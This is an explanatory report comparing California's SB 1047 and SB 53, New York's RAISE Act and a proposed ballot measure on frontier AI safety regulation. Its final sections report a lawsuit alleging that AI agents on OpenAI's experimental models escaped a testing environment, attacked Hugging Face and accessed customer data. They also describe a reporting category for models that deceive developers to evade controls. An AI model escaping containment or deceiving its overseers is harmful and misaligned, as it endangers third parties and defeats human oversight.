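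Wiener answered that the bill applied to companies doing business in California, wherever they were based. He said the technology industry had wrongly made the same prediction about the state's privacy law. Gandhi quoted AnnaLee Saxenian, a Berkeley scholar of Silicon Valley, who expected the region to withstand "reasonable regulation that carries a small burden of compliance."

A company therefore could not have escaped the bill by moving its head office to Texas. Lofgren also warned that companies might keep some models out of California, as Meta had done in Europe, and that remained possible. A company would have had to weigh the cost of compliance against the loss of customers in what Gandhi called the world's fifth-largest economy. The amendments made staying in that market less risky by limiting penalties. But in September the California Chamber of Commerce still predicted that the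 bill would drive investment to other technology hubs "both inside and outside the U.S."

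## Which parts of the August compromise returned in later laws?

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, so none of the August amendments became law. Exactly a year later, according to the National Law Review, he signed another of Wiener's AI safety bills, SB 53. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. Both laws allow penalties before anyone is harmed, which the August amendments had largely ruled out. SB 53 does not impose a general duty of care or require outside audits, and neither did the announced terms of the New York law. Of the two laws, only New York's created a dedicated office.

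### Did the veto turn on anything that changed in August?

Newsom objected mainly to the choice of models the bill covered. He argued in the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security," because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) also gives this reason first.

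The August amendments had barely addressed that question, so Newsom could have made the same objection to the July text. They kept the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million, and added a $10 million floor for fine-tuning, which made the bill depend slightly more on cost.

Newsom's other complaints were a little closer to what the amendments addressed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) quotes him. He wrote that SB 1047 ignored whether a system worked in high-risk settings, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system. The legislature had just softened the main standard from reasonable assurance to reasonable care, but that change could not have resolved his complaint, which was more about where the standards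 applied than how strict they were.

Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe, and wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable." But the amendments had weakened enforcement by removing the main penalty for most breaches that had not hurt anyone. He also rejected OpenAI's main argument against the bill, that California had no role in regulating AI's national security risks.

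The veto is therefore poor evidence that the August concessions were either too small or too large. Newsom may also have had reasons he did not state. SB 53, which he later signed, casts some doubt on the objection he stressed most, that SB 1047 overlooked small, specialized models. SB 53 leaves them out too, because it keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and reserves most of its duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The lighter burden on developers probably mattered more to Newsom than his veto message suggests.

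### What happened to SB 53 in August and September 2025?

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend how California should regulate the most advanced models. One of its three leaders was Fei-Fei Li, who had publicly opposed SB 1047. The group published its report in June 2025, and Wiener rewrote SB 53 to follow many of the report's recommendations on transparency and incident reporting.

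SB 53 then came before Wicks's committee, as SB 1047 had a year earlier. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025), an analysis dated 20 August, describes a bill that would have required yearly outside audits from 2030. Maximum penalties would have ranged from $10,000 to $10 million, rising with the danger and the developer's knowledge. The bill would also have let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by regulation.

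By 5 September the audits and the power to make regulations were gone, and the highest penalty was $1 million. The privacy committee attributed these cuts to "opposition concerns" but did not separate the changes made in Appropriations from later ones. Cost is again a weak explanation for some of the cuts. The Department of Justice expected to spend about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, mostly on eight staff. Developers would have hired the auditors, so dropping the audits saved the state only the work of handling summaries and enforcing the audit rules, and lowering the maximum penalty could only reduce the state's income.

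The table compares the four design choices in the enrolled SB 1047 and the later measures.

| | SB 1047, enrolled | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53, signed | RAISE Act, terms announced at signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated regulator | No office, but a Board approved an existing agency's rules | None | None | Office within the Department of Financial Services |
| Penalties before harm | Main penalty only for an imminent risk | Up to $10 million | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
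| General duty of care | Yes | No | No | None announced |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | Yearly from 2030 | Not required | None announced |

### Who oversees developers under SB 53?

SB 53 divides oversight among existing state agencies. Developers report serious incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters. The Attorney General receives employees' warnings and takes developers to court. Starting in 2027, the Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to change the definitions that determine which companies the law covers.

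SB 53's process for changing the computing threshold is weaker than the one in the August compromise, which would have let a state agency change the threshold by regulation. Under SB 53, the department can only recommend a change, and the legislature must pass another bill to make it.

One of the Frontier Model Division's lost duties returned. The August amendments had left nobody responsible for publishing anonymized incident reports, but SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to send an anonymized summary to the legislature and the Governor each year from 2027. However, according to the California Legislature's digest of SB 53, the underlying reports are exempt from the public records law, an exemption that the enrolled SB 1047 did not include.

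### Penalties came back, but smaller

*Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, as published on Public.Law, sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for a large developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or does not follow its own safety framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The section does not require actual harm or imminent risk.

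Suppose Larkspur, the imaginary developer, has $600 million in annual revenue and publishes no framework. SB 53 immediately exposes it to a penalty of up to $1 million. The enrolled SB 1047 would have allowed only a court order unless there was harm or an imminent risk.

The privacy committee called SB 53's enforcement "much more lenient" than SB 1047's. That is true after a disaster, when Larkspur, in the earlier example, could have owed up to $20 million under SB 1047. It is less clearly true before one. With a 1 in 100 chance of harm, the expected penalty for a missing protocol under SB 1047 was at most $200,000. SB 53's penalty is up to $1 million whether or not harm follows, which is five times as much if the state detects every breach.

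Neither sum is much money for a large company. For a developer just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. The penalty probably works mainly because a developer that breaks its promises could face a public lawsuit.

### Promises in place of a duty of care

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The framework must cover specified topics, including cybersecurity, the use of outside evaluators and the dangers of using a model inside the company, but the law sets no minimum standard for how the developer handles them.

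If Larkspur wrote that two of its own employees would judge whether each model could help someone make a pathogen, and they did, it would have kept its promise. Under the enrolled SB 1047, the Attorney General could have argued that this fell short of reasonable care and compared it with the practices of Larkspur's rivals. SB 53 also gives a cautious lawyer more reason to recommend vague promises, because it penalizes a developer for breaking an ambitious commitment but not for making a modest one. Ordinary negligence law still applies if someone is injured.

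The Chamber of Progress, which opposed the bill, argued that it demanded impractical planning for "every conceivable misuse scenario," according to the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the Assembly floor. According to the same analysis, the bill prescribed no particular standards and only required developers to explain "whether and how" they managed catastrophic risks. The trade group had a better argument about startups, since writing and publishing plans takes time, but the final revenue threshold spared small companies most of that work.

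Without mandatory audits, outsiders have a smaller role in checking these plans. Large developers must disclose how much third parties helped assess a new model, and a company that used none can presumably say so. The privacy committee noted that the deleted audits had matched the expert group's emphasis on independent evaluation. It also pointed out that contractors, including outside testers and auditors, had lost their whistleblower protection.

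### How close is SB 53 to Anthropic's 2024 proposal?

SB 53 resembles the proposal in Anthropic's July 2024 letter more than it does SB 1047. Under SB 53, developers decide what to promise in their published plans, and the state enforces honesty about those plans and compliance with them.

Several smaller requests that the legislature had refused or only partly granted in 2024 also reappeared. Developers have 15 days to report most serious incidents, as Anthropic had asked, but they must warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The whistleblower rules do not cover contractors. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, a broader exclusion than the one Anthropic had sought for military and intelligence operations.

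However, a false statement does not break the honesty rule if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. This protects a company that honestly misjudges its model, but the Attorney General may have trouble proving that a confident statement about an uncertain risk was unreasonable.

SB 53 also lacks the second half of Anthropic's plan, a rule tying a developer's liability after a catastrophe to the quality of its protocol. A court might still consider the developer's framework in a negligence case, but the statute does not require it to.

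Anthropic supported SB 53, and the passages the privacy committee quotes do not repeat that request. Anthropic praised the bill for requiring disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts," and said it put into practice the expert group's principle of "trust but verify." The final bill no longer included audits, so verification depended largely on employees willing to speak up and outsiders reading what companies chose to publish.

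The narrower bill, SB 53, also softened some of the opposition. The California Chamber of Commerce, which had told legislators that no amount of clarification could fix SB 1047, was listed in September 2025 as opposing SB 53 unless it was amended, as were TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group remained opposed outright, although the committee warned that some groups might not have had time to react to the latest changes.

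### New York's office

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it, was stricter than California's bill. According to the privacy committee's comparison, it set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation of its transparency rules and up to $30 million for later ones, and gave developers 72 hours to report an incident.

Hochul signed the bill after legislators agreed to amend it. Under the terms her office announced, the state's attorney general could seek penalties for failing to file reports or making false statements, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The amendments cut the bill's highest penalties by 90%, the same proportion as California's cut three months earlier, and kept the 72-hour deadline.

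It also created an oversight office within the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, to assess large developers and publish yearly reports. The office is the closest equivalent in either state to the Frontier Model Division because its officials have the continuing job of monitoring AI developers. Its value will depend on whether the department can hire people who understand the models, a problem California officials had already foreseen in 2024. The law was due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

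### A proposal for a much stronger regulator

A proposed California ballot measure, described in a January estimate by the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), would have gone far beyond SB 1047. A seven-member California AI Safety Commission would have registered the largest AI companies, reviewed their plans for preventing harm, and certified them each year. It could also have delayed some increases in a model's capabilities and issued emergency orders. The Frontier Model Division would have had none of those powers.

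The penalties were also on a different scale. The commission could fine a company up to 20 percent of its California revenue, so one with $2 billion in revenue there could owe up to $400 million. Executives could face personal penalties of up to $1 million per violation and, for certain willful conduct, two to six years in prison.

The office expected the measure to cost tens of millions of dollars a year, compared with an earlier estimate of $5 million to $10 million for the Division and its Board. Fees, assessments and penalties paid by AI companies would generally cover the cost, and the General Fund would advance up to $10 million if the first fees were not enough. The office also said that companies might respond by changing their research or investment in California, with uncertain effects on tax revenue.

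California prepares these estimates before a measure's supporters can collect signatures, so the estimate is not evidence that the proposal had much public support or reached the ballot.

### Has California enforced any of this?

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance." The state does not appear to have brought a case over the release or sought SB 53's penalties from anyone by early December 2026.

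California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under laws older and more general than SB 53. The title page of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites a provision on public nuisances and the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. It does not cite SB 53, although lawyers can use a breach of another statute to prove an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

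The case concerns a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the complaint, agents running on OpenAI's experimental models escaped a testing environment and attacked the platform for about two and a half days. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous, had removed safeguards for the tests, missed signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its precautions. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports a company spokesperson's reply that the lawsuit singles out OpenAI over a problem "identified by every major AI lab."

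California sued after harm that fell well short of a catastrophe. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the attackers gained access to five customer datasets. In the complaint, the state also describes a continuing danger and requests court orders to end it. General law therefore allowed the Attorney General to seek the kind of injunction that the August amendments would have made available under SB 1047, though in this case the state did so only after an attack.

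The money at stake is harder to estimate. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. OpenAI has acknowledged losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 of those incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. If it instead counted each misled customer as a violation, the total could be far larger. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

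Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents, and SB 53 may not have required it to report most of the others. The September 2025 amendments limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, so a developer that loses control of a model must report it on that ground only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. SB 1047 would have required a report, both before and after the August amendments, when a model acting on its own demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt.
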